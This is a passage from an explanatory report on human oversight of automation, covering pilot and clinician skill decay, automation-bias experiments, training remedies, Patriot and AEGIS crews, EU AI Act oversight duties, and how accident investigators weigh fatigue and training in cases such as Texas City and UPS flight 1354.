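The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the warnings that normally identify such failures. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said that something was wrong, but only 11 checked the other altimeters, and 12 strayed from their altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 pilots slowed down until the stall warning went off. Half of the pilots set it off at least four times, and one did so 13 times. The pilots were good at noticing faults but much worse at diagnosing them and acting in time.

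Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following the flight computer's work lose the skill of doing it themselves. With 16 pilots, however, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. People who are easily distracted might also navigate badly even if they had never used a flight computer.

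Nobody had tested these pilots earlier in their careers, so the experiment cannot measure how much skill they had lost. Decay is a convincing explanation for the navigation errors, because all 16 had once trained thoroughly in the old method. It is less convincing for their difficulty with the instrument failures, because three of the 16 did not report much initial training in puzzling readings, and the seven who at least sometimes practised them in refresher courses did no better than the rest. Some pilots may never have learned to diagnose an unfamiliar failure.

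### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. This account follows the 2012 final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau.

The captain had gone to rest and left two co-pilots in charge. Just after 2:10 a.m., ice crystals blocked the speed sensors, the speed readings dropped, and the autopilot disconnected. The co-pilot in the right seat took the controls and raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000 and slowed. The other co-pilot said almost at once that they had lost the speed readings, and asked him several times to descend.

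The speed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds. But 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound continuously. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The co-pilot mostly kept raising it. When the captain returned, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

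Missing training explains much more about the crash than inattention does, because the crew noticed the failure immediately. All three pilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator in 2008 or 2009, the co-pilot at the controls only four months before the crash. But the co-pilots had no high-altitude practice in either the procedure or flying the aircraft by hand. The simulator crews also knew what was coming, so they did not experience the surprise or the confusing messages of a real failure. Air France's refresher training did not cover stalls.

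Airline pilots almost never fly by hand at cruising altitude, so the co-pilots had little skill at it to lose. Other crews had also failed to use the unreliable-airspeed procedure and had treated stall warnings as false. These failures, like the misunderstanding shared by the Asiana pilots, point to a gap in what airlines taught.

Skill decay may still have contributed. In the six months before the crash, the co-pilot at the controls flew 368 hours but made only 18 take-offs and 16 landings, which is when pilots do most of their hand flying. An internal Air France review had found that the flying abilities of its long-haul pilots, and of those who had trained from scratch for the airline, were sometimes poor. The BEA thought that training practices limited pilots' ability to acquire and maintain basic skills. The lack of high-altitude and stall training is documented, but without earlier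 tests of these pilots, nobody can say whether their skills had decayed or how much each problem contributed.

The aircraft also made recovery harder. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed became too low for the computers to accept as valid, and started again when the co-pilot lowered the nose. At least twice, he responded by raising the nose again. In 2011, the bureau recommended mandatory training in manual flying at high altitude, according to The Independent. That would fill the gap in training, but pilots would still have to trust a stall warning that came back when they correctly lowered the nose.

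### Doctors who use AI on some days

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) directly tested what happens when experts go back to working without AI. They studied 19 doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, at four Polish centres that introduced AI to mark possible growths. After the AI was introduced, whether it was on depended on the date.

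In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before AI was introduced and 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. This fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

This was an observational study, and AI was not the only thing that changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The study included 1,382 colonoscopies from the later period and 795 from the earlier one. If doctors hurried, they would have found fewer adenomas, but the study had no data on how long each examination took. The largest falls were at the two centres that had started with the highest detection rates, as one would expect if those rates had been unusually high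 by chance.

Another reason for doubt is that doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the patients they examined with AI in the later period, compared with 28.4% of those they examined without it a few months earlier. If the software helped and only unaided skill had declined, the later figure should have been higher than the earlier one. A change in patients or workload could have lowered the later results both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues interpret the same figures differently, suggesting that trials may exaggerate the benefits of AI because using it makes doctors worse when they work without it.

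Even if AI caused the fall, "skill decay" may be the wrong term. The doctors were still doing 47% of their colonoscopies without AI, so they had plenty of practice. They also had an average of 27.6 years' experience, so they are unlikely to have forgotten in three months how to recognise an adenoma. A change in habit is more plausible. For example, they may have searched the screen less actively because they had grown used to the software's marks.

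In a letter, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may have shifted their effort to other parts of the examination, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the software is missing or wrong. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses and that trials now had to establish whether the effect was real.

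Later evidence is more reassuring. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at a Japanese hospital that had installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. Over three years and 4,712 colonoscopies, detection without AI did not decline, and it kept improving among doctors who had started with high detection rates. The study covered only one hospital, and an editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that developers of the software were on the research team.

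*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. It counted the patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
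| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's detection rate after the AI was removed differed clearly from its rate before. The result for experienced doctors is still compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Some inexperienced doctors did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, and the inexperienced group may also have improved simply by doing the job for longer.

The Polish and Norwegian results can both be right. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may wear off after the AI is removed. That would help little in a hospital where the software is on in some rooms and off in others. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the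 Polish one.

### Operators who seldom run the plant by hand

A large refinery unit can run for years between planned shutdowns, so an operator may start one up only a few times in a career. Between start-ups, software called advanced process control makes many of the adjustments that operators once made.

The human-factors engineer Dave Strobhar described an experiment on skill loss in Chemical Processing's *Study Reveals Advanced Process Control Can Degrade Operator Skills* (2023). James Henry of Lamar University spent about three weeks training engineering students to run a simulated debutaniser, a column that separates butane and lighter gases from heavier liquids. The software then took over for different lengths of time. Students lost about 10% of their skill after one week. After two weeks, their accuracy had fallen from about 60% to 30%, and it stayed there when the software ran longer.

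Strobhar expects working operators to perform better than students but to lose skill in the same pattern. The pattern may also differ, because the students had only just learned the task and people retain well-practised skills for longer. The study supports the industry's suspicion that automation erodes skill, but it cannot be used to estimate how quickly a particular refinery's operators lose theirs. Strobhar founded the industry research centre that commissioned the work, and he does not say how many students took part.

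### Practising without the machine

The obvious remedy is to turn the automation off regularly. In 2013 the FAA urged airlines to encourage hand flying in suitable conditions, and many allow it. The benefit also depends on which systems the pilot turns off. Eleven of the 16 pilots in the NASA experiment at least sometimes turned off the autopilot but kept using the flight director, a display that shows them how to move the controls. Casner and colleagues think that following its instructions is probably not enough to keep instrument scanning sharp. Flying this way also gives no practice in navigation, because the flight computer still works out the route. Pilots could therefore meet a rule that counted only hours of hand flying without practicing the skills that fade fastest.

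Some plants have turned off advanced control for a week at a time. Strobhar calls this very expensive training and suggests an hour in a shift instead, although he has no data on how much practice is enough. If five operators each ran a unit by hand for one hour a week, advanced control would be off for 5 hours out of 168, or 3% of the time. If it were turned off for one week in every 13, it would be off 8% of the time, and operators who lost skill as quickly as the students did would be back at their lowest level two weeks after each week of practice.

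Van de Sande and colleagues recommend periods of routine work or simulation with the AI off, but in hospitals, routine work without AI could harm patients. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found a polyp in about eight more patients per 100 with AI than before they had it, so a trainee who practises without it on real patients may miss some polyps. Experienced doctors found no more with AI, so they could practise without it at little risk to patients. But the Polish doctors already had regular days without AI, and their unaided detection still fell. If AI caused that fall, unaided practice alone does not prevent it.

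Simulators avoid the risk to patients and passengers, and they are the only realistic way for airline pilots to practise hand flying at cruising height. Drills that trainees expect have limited value, as the Air France crew's training showed. Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots who practised instrument failures did no better because their airlines repeated a few familiar failures.

Even watching a video can help people recall a skill, according to a review of skill decay in high-risk industries by Marina Klostermann and colleagues, described by Ruhr University Bochum (2022). Employees with less experience gained more from practical exercises. An experienced operator may therefore need only a reminder, while someone who barely learned the task needs to practice it again.

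A less demanding option is to keep people thinking through the task while the machine does it. A pilot could work out when to start the descent before looking at the computer's answer. Casner and colleagues recommend studying this, but they doubt whether people can keep their minds on automation that seldom fails.

### Which skills are worth keeping

Practicing every skill that a machine now performs better than a person would waste time. A manual skill is most worth practicing when someone would need it before help could arrive and the process cannot safely stop. According to Chemical Processing, some batch plants have become so complex that their owners accept that operators can't run them by hand. That is reasonable if the plant can shut down safely. An aircraft at 35,000 feet cannot stop, so its pilots need to be able to fly it without reliable airspeed readings.

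By this standard, the difficulty that pilots in Casner and colleagues' study had diagnosing instrument failures is more serious than their difficulty navigating without a flight computer. Pilots who lose their flight computer can usually ask air traffic controllers for directions, but nobody on the ground can diagnose a false airspeed reading for them within a minute. Training time is therefore probably better spent on unusual instrument failures than on navigating by radio beacons.

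Doctors should stay able to detect growths during colonoscopy without AI mainly so that they can check the software. The need for a backup is a weaker reason, since a hospital can usually rebook the patient if the software breaks down. The software's advantage depends on which findings are counted. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, points out that doctors without AI found more large adenomas than doctors using it, and found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. It suggests that AI may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths. The patients were not randomly assigned, so the groups may have differed from the start. But if the letter is right, a doctor who can find only what the software marks would miss the growths that matter most.

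## What training can and cannot repair

Better training is an obvious remedy for overseers who don't know what a mode or an error code means. It is less clear that training helps those who know how to catch a failure but don't look for it properly. Researchers have tried several kinds of training on these overseers, with very different results.

### Warnings and practice

In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both novices and experts, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. They also said that neither training nor instructions could prevent automation bias. Their conclusions leave open whether some kinds of training make these errors less common.

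Knowing about the problem is not enough to prevent it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes a 2016 email from Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, who presumably had better access to information about the limits of the company's driver-assistance system than almost any other driver. After testing the system, he wrote that he had driven past his exits because he was absorbed in emails or calls, and added, "I know, I know, not a recommended use".

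Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, ran an experiment that separates a lack of skill from a failure to use it. They trained 56 engineering students to run the simulated life-support plant from the Berlin night experiment, and all passed a test on diagnosing its faults. The next day, 14 students diagnosed every fault by hand. The other 42 had an aid that named the fault, and in some versions also recommended or carried out the repair. The experimenters told these students that the aid was not perfect and asked them to check each diagnosis before acting on it.

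After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students using it followed it. Of the 14 students who worked without the aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. If the two groups were equally skilled, lack of skill would explain only about three of the errors made with the aid. The group without the aid had more practice by then, which may account for some of the gap, but teaching the others to diagnose faults better would probably have prevented few of their errors.

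Training is still useful, because someone who does not know how a system fails cannot check it sensibly. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army report on air defence, argues that automation often increases the training people need, because they have to learn to run the system both with and without automation.

### Letting people see the aid fail

Experiencing a failure works better than being warned about one. Bahner, Hueper and Manzey (2008) tested this with 24 people and an earlier version of the same kind of simulation. Participants who saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who did not. In the main experiment, about a fifth of all participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and most of those who did had not checked it fully. In a related experiment the same year, 75% of participants followed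 one, so the rate depends heavily on the set-up.

In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave 88 students the most automated version of the aid. Half the students saw it give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. It then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one.

| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it, no earlier failure | Followed it, after one earlier failure |
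|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both | 9 of 44 | 2 of 44 |

If the earlier failure made no difference, a gap as large as 9 against 2 would occur about 5% of the time. Nearly all of the benefit was in the short sessions. In the long sessions, the difference was one student, which might mean the effect wears off within two hours.

The students' checking suggests otherwise. In the long sessions, those who had seen the aid fail consulted 97.4% of the readings they needed, against 92.0% for the others, and the difference lasted throughout. Their trust in the aid dropped sharply after the first failure and then slowly recovered, but they went on checking. The groups are too small to show which of these results better indicates how long the protection lasts.

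Employers would need the effect to last for months. The first failure in this experiment came during the working session, at most about two hours before the one used as the test, so it was more like a recent scare than a training course. Planting occasional failures during normal work, as some airports do with images of weapons, would keep the experience recent, but employers would need a reliable way to withdraw the false output before anyone acted on it.

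### Checking and still accepting a wrong answer

Some people follow an automated aid's wrong advice even after making every necessary check. In the first experiment, 18 students followed wrong advice, and only seven of them had skipped a necessary check. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed, and those readings plainly contradicted the aid.

While the aid was right, the students who would later catch its mistake spent about as long on each reading as those who would miss it. When the aid was wrong, the students who caught the mistake slowed down, evidently because something did not fit, while the others continued at their usual pace.

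Manzey and colleagues tested what such people had taken in by stopping the second experiment as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, and asking what the readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted it. Six of them had not checked fully, and one had noticed the contradiction but followed the aid anyway and could not clearly say why. The other four had opened all the right readings but could not report them correctly. Three said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, when it was much too low. Among the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall everything they had checked.

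Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". After a run of correct diagnoses, a person still opens the usual readings, as the training required, but expects each one to confirm the aid's diagnosis and only glances at it. The questionnaire can't fully establish that this happened, because the students answered after making their decision. Some may have seen the low flow and then misremembered it as fitting the diagnosis they had just accepted. Four people are also too few to show how common the problem is.

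This is still a serious problem for employers who measure diligence by counting checks. In the first experiment, 11 of the 18 students would have looked faultless in a log of the readings they opened, and telling them to check more would have achieved nothing.

They might have done better if they had been required to make their own diagnosis before seeing the aid's. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a medical review, recommends that clinicians practise doing this and looking for contradictions, and that they work through simulated cases in which the AI is wrong. These recommendations are untested. Asking people to write down each reading would probably help less, since Bainbridge observed that operators can log numbers without noticing what they are. An independent diagnosis is harder to make without thinking, but making one takes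 up much of the time the aid saves.

Making checks easier may achieve more than training people to do difficult ones. Students in the first experiment completed 98% of the necessary steps when a check required two readings, but only 91% when they also had to adjust the system and watch the result. Students whose aid made repairs for them were the most likely to skip the adjustments.

### Practising for surprises

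Drills that pilots expect, like those the Air France 447 crew had, give them no practice in recognising a problem. In a 2017 study by Annemarie Landman and colleagues, 20 airline pilots followed the steps for recovering from a stall less well when the stall surprised them than when they expected it.

In 2018, Landman and colleagues tested whether unpredictable and varied practice prepares pilots for surprises. Twenty pilots practised flying a simulated aircraft that had become hard to control. Ten of them faced predictable problems, while the other ten faced varied problems without knowing what to expect. The second group coped better with a new problem that surprised them. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the groups were small, but the result supports varying the scenarios in existing training, which an airline can do without buying more simulator time.

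Teaching a general routine for handling surprise has had mixed results. In a later experiment by the same group, pilots who had learned a short mnemonic for calming down and assessing the situation made better decisions, but some went through the mnemonic before dealing with an urgent problem.

Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody knows about. Hawley and colleagues add that engineers can foresee some faults that have never happened, but may not know how the system would behave in them. At best, varied practice teaches people to recognise that a situation does not fit the usual pattern and to compare several sources of information before choosing a procedure.

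### Training clinicians to use AI

Courses in using AI usually combine instruction with some practice. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

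The trial ran from June to August 2025. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult conventional sources and advice from ChatGPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. For half of the physicians, chosen at random, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted the model.

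The physicians scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning with unaltered advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. These figures are averages over all six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the errors affected only those three cases, the adjusted drop in reasoning scores on them was about 28 percentage points.

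The trial shows that a 20-hour course does not make physicians immune to bad advice. It can't show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it. Flawed advice might have hurt untrained physicians' performance just as much, or more. The trial also had no group working without AI, so we don't know whether the physicians given flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

An earlier trial of 60 physicians in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, also trained all participants. To measure the effect of a course, researchers would have to randomly assign physicians to take it or not, and then give some of each group flawed advice. They would also need to include correct advice, because if all the advice were wrong, a course that made physicians reject all advice from the model would look like a success.

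Teachers have begun to include practice with AI earlier in medical education. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students attended a lecture on the abilities and limits of AI, then did an exercise with a chatbot. The Berlin experiments suggest that such exercises will help more if the chatbot is sometimes wrong and the students find out.

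Medical training itself offers some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
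| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would see little value in experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to give the correct rating, although they still gave the wrong one more than half of the time. A hospital also can't provide experience in a course, and people who stay in radiology for many years may differ from beginners in other ways.

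*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a smaller simulation study with 20 radiology residents, found a larger difference. The odds of automation bias among the more senior residents were 0.09 times those among the juniors. If juniors showed the bias half of the time, seniors would show it about 8% of the time. The estimate is imprecise because the study had so few participants, and the residents worked from written descriptions rather than images.

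The people who most need protection from the software's mistakes may also gain the most from it. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* found that an AI aid was especially useful to inexperienced clinicians. But participants' accuracy was 62.5% when the aid's suggestion was correct and 40.0% when it was wrong. A clinic that let only experts use the aid would be safer from its mistakes but would lose much of its benefit.

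### How Patriot and AEGIS crews learned to supervise

An organisation's training also teaches people how far to trust a machine. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's AEGIS are similar air defence systems. Both can automatically identify and fire at a threat while a person watches and can stop the engagement, but the two services have taken opposite attitudes to this automation.

In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years of work on such systems, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the Army reduced its crews' training and experience after Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War. Training focused on qualifying crews for duty by having them carry out fixed procedures, which the Army's own inquiry criticised as "rote drills". Crews also learned to trust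 the system without question.

The drills did not cover the situation that led to the loss of the F-18. After the first accident, commanders kept the system in automatic mode but put its launchers on standby, so that someone would take a second look before it fired. Radar interference then produced a false missile track. The officer in charge ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired once a launcher was ready. According to Hawley, the officer either did not know that the units were in automatic mode or forgot what the order would do.

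Semi-automatic operation was not a reliable safeguard either. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents, the system could not fire without a person's approval, and the operator approved an attack on a misidentified target. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

The Army later added similar incidents to its training and taught crews how to question the system's identifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that courses were not much longer, that people still moved on before they were proficient, and that the same kinds of error recurred in tests when events did not follow the script. Hawley had warned the Army about these dangers in 1992, so he has an interest in showing that it should have listened, but his account of the rote training agrees with the Army inquiry.

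The Navy prefers human judgement. Several qualified sailors help identify an aircraft, and they can do so manually even when AEGIS is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual tells them that the equipment that distinguishes friend from enemy may be faulty.

Three years before that manual, the AEGIS cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the system had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft. The crew would have been right to trust it, but they were fighting Iranian boats at the time and reported a descending military aircraft.

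Kahn and colleagues treat the disaster as evidence that people trained to be sceptical can still make fatal mistakes. The manual came later, so it cannot show how the Vincennes crew had been trained. It also says that sailors must assume an aircraft is an enemy if time is short and the equipment gives no correct response. This rule makes scepticism dangerous, because doubting the machine does not make a crew slower to fire if its default is to attack.

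The comparison has other limits. Patriot crews had to deal with ballistic missiles, which leave little time for human judgement, and a few accidents cannot show which service trained its people better. The accidents do show that people can die when operators trust an automated system too much or too little.

Signal detection theory explains why teaching people to trust or doubt a machine has limited value. Suppose an overseer catches 69% of a machine's errors and wrongly rejects 7% of its correct outputs, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of 2. A stern warning might lower the overseer's criterion (c) for rejecting an output enough to catch 84% of the errors, but the overseer would then also reject 16% of the correct outputs. If training instead raised sensitivity to 3 and left the criterion unchanged, the overseer would also catch 84% of the errors but would wrongly reject only about 2% of the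 correct outputs.

Raising sensitivity takes practice at telling good outputs from bad ones. Hawley recommends hands-on training with "tough cases" that stretch people's understanding of the system. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) cites supporting research on remote ship monitoring. Skilled operators were better at avoiding unnecessary interventions and at managing emergencies, even with several alarms going off.

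### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some overseers to be competent. Article 4, which began to apply in February 2025, requires companies that provide or use AI systems to take measures to give their staff a sufficient level of "AI literacy". The level required depends on the staff's knowledge and experience and on how they will use the system.

Two further articles cover high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' abilities and limits, interpret their output, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

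In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 43% of the students who had the aid followed its wrong diagnosis despite the warning to check, which shows the weakness of relying on awareness. An employer could give overseers everything that Article 14 describes and get the same result. Article 26's mention of authority and support therefore matters because a trained overseer without the time to reach an independent judgement has little chance of using the training.

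In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the Act to remove companies' direct duty to ensure AI literacy. The Commission and national governments would instead have encouraged companies to provide it. Article 26's requirement for competent overseers is separate from that duty. The final amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

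The Act sets no minimum hours of training and no test for overseers. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, requires organisations to decide what competence their staff need and to keep evidence that staff have it. Each organisation chooses its own evidence, so a certificate of attendance could be enough.

A better test would mix wrong outputs with correct ones and measure how well the overseer tells them apart. It would need to be fairly long, because by the statistical rule of three, an overseer who caught all of 30 planted errors could still be missing up to 10% of errors of that kind. An employer who planted one error a month in each overseer's normal work would need two and a half years to reach 30.

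## When fatigue or poor training is named as the cause of an accident

Investigators often find that an overseer involved in an accident was tired or poorly trained. That alone explains little, because many people on uneventful shifts are too. To call either condition a cause, an investigator has to show that the condition was present, that the error was of a kind the condition produces, and that a rested or properly trained person in the same position would probably have acted differently.

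The last requirement is the hardest to meet. If tired people make an error R times as often as rested people would in the same situation, the share of tired people's errors that rest would have prevented is

share prevented = (R − 1) / R

A schedule probably caused a given error only if such errors are more than twice as common on it as on the alternative. In the 2004 Boston hospital trial, doctors made 1.36 times as many serious errors on the traditional schedule as on one with shorter shifts, so shorter shifts would have prevented only about 26% of the errors made on the traditional schedule. Serious diagnostic errors were more than five times as common on the traditional schedule, so shorter shifts would have prevented more than 80% of those. Blaming the schedule would therefore usually be right for a serious diagnostic error and usually wrong for a serious error of unknown kind.

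The formula assumes that tiredness never prevents an error. Investigators also rarely have a figure for R, so they must rely on judgement.

### How investigators reach a finding

The NTSB's *Methodology for Investigating Operator Fatigue in a Transportation Accident* (2006) starts with four questions. Had the operator slept little, or less than usual, in the previous 72 hours? Did the accident happen at a time of reduced alertness, such as 3 to 5 a.m.? Had the operator been awake for a long time? Does the evidence suggest inaction or inattention? If any answer is yes, the investigator looks further.

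PHMSA, the US pipeline regulator, adapted this method. Its investigators first establish whether the operator was susceptible to fatigue, then whether the operator's behaviour was consistent with it. These steps cover the first two parts of the causal test but not the third. Missing an alarm is consistent with fatigue, but also with distraction, overwork or never having learned what the alarm meant.

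If sleep records are poor, investigators may also reason in a circle, using the operator's inattention as the main evidence for the fatigue that supposedly caused it. *A Method for Applying Fatigue Science to Accident Investigation* (2015) notes that estimates of the share of transport accidents due to fatigue vary greatly, and attributes much of the variation to investigators' methods.

Investigators can check for poor training by comparing courses and test records with what the task required. This can show that a course left something out, but the person may have learned it elsewhere.

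Investigators can use a substitution test to judge what someone else would have done. The test puts a comparable person in the same situation, usually in a simulator. Records of how other crews acted in similar situations are a cheaper source of evidence, as the Davis-Besse incident was for Three Mile Island.

Hindsight can distort all these judgements. In 1991, Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to rate the care in 21 cases that had harmed a patient. The researchers wrote two versions of each case, which differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. When a temporary injury was changed to a permanent one, the share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points. An investigator also knows which gauge was wrong and which warning mattered, so the correct action can seem more obvious than it was at the time.

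### Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005, a distillation tower at BP's Texas City refinery overflowed while operators were restarting it. The liquid formed a flammable vapour cloud that exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. According to the CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), liquid had been entering the unit for three hours while none was leaving.

The control-room operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row. He usually slept five to six hours a night and felt most rested with seven. Assuming he lost 1.5 hours a night, the CSB calculated a sleep debt of 43.5 hours. The two-week experiment by Van Dongen and colleagues suggests that someone with a debt that large would lapse at least as often as someone who had missed a night's sleep. The comparison is rough, because the operator estimated his own sleep and the experiment lasted half as long, but he was very likely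 impaired.

His errors are also consistent with fatigue. The pressure in the tower spiked several times, and the operators tried to lower it without working out why it was rising. The CSB describes this kind of fixation as a typical effect of fatigue. But wrong information can also cause fixation. A supervisor who had left for a family emergency phoned in shortly after 1 p.m. and also focused on the pressure, suggesting that the crew open a valve to relieve it.

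The operator had misleading information that more sleep would not have corrected. At 1:04 p.m., about 16 minutes before the explosion, the level gauge showed 7.9 feet of liquid in the tower when the true level was 158 feet. The reading had been falling, as he expected it to when the tower heated up. A separate high-level alarm failed to sound, and the glass for checking the level by eye was too dirty to read.

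Training might have helped more. Operators can check a level reading with a material balance, which compares the liquid going in with the liquid coming out. None was coming out, so the unit had to be filling up, whatever the gauge indicated. BP had not taught its operators why this calculation mattered or what could happen if a tower overfilled. The control system made the check harder by showing the two flows on separate screens.

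Even a trained operator might not have had time to make the check. BP estimated that running the operator's three units in steady conditions took about 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift, and the start-up added to that work. Internal reviews in 1999 and 2001 had called for a second control-room operator during start-ups, but he was alone at the controls.

Other crews had similar failures. In 1994, operators overfilled another tower in the same unit while a faulty gauge misled them. In December 2005, nine months after the explosion, a newly installed gauge failed during a start-up at BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana, and a tower there overfilled too. Those crews may also have been tired, but the repetition suggests that better-rested operators at Texas City could have made the same mistake.

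The CSB concluded that fatigue had likely contributed to the accident and that inadequate training had also contributed. The evidence is stronger for training, because the operator could have discovered that the gauge was wrong by knowing how to do a material balance. Both problems came from cost-cutting. Between 1998 and 2004 the training department's budget fell from $2.8 million to $1.4 million and its staff from 28 to 8, and an independent panel judged the refinery's heavy overtime to be a symptom of understaffing. EHS Today's *Anatomy of a Tragedy* quotes the CSB's warning that "simply targeting the mistakes" of operators and supervisors would miss the organisational causes.

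### UPS flight 1354

Just before 5 a.m. on 14 August 2013, a UPS cargo plane crashed short of the runway at Birmingham, Alabama, killing both pilots. According to the NTSB's *Crash During a Nighttime Nonprecision Instrument Approach to Landing* (2014), the longest runway was closed, and the only one available had no ground equipment to guide the descent. The crew therefore planned to follow a descent path from the flight computer.

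The computer still held an old direct route to the airport, which made its descent path meaningless. The captain did not ask the first officer to check the route, and she did not check it. When the autopilot failed to follow the path, the captain switched, without telling her, to a mode that holds a chosen rate of descent. He then descended at 1,500 feet a minute, about twice the normal rate.

The crew should have stopped descending at 1,200 feet above sea level unless they could see the runway. The captain mentioned this altitude but flew through it. The first officer did not make the required calls as they approached and reached it. Both pilots expected to come out of the clouds at about 1,000 feet above the ground, because a UPS system had automatically removed the remarks about variable cloud from their weather report. They saw the runway only a few seconds before hitting trees.

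The evidence of fatigue is much stronger for the first officer than for the other pilot. In *Flight Crew Factors*, a presentation from the investigation, Wilson estimates that she had a sleep debt of about nine hours when she returned to duty two days before the crash. The day before the crash, she had less than five and a half hours available for sleep. She knew she was very tired but did not report it. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, investigators partly reconstructed her rest from her use of electronic devices. Such records can show when someone was awake, but not whether they slept between uses.

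The captain had napped at home and booked rooms to sleep in between flights. The NTSB found only that fatigue from his body clock "may have been present". His mistakes matched weaknesses instructors had noted when he flew this type of approach in training. Limited competence is therefore a better-supported explanation for his mistakes than fatigue, even though the NTSB found that both pilots met the federal training requirements.

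Fatigue could explain the first officer's missed calls, but so could the rapid descent or the fact that she was looking out of the window. The NTSB attributes the missed calls to all three. With the airport about 650 feet above sea level, she had roughly 18 seconds between her 1,000-foot call and the minimum altitude, compared with 36 seconds at the normal rate of descent.

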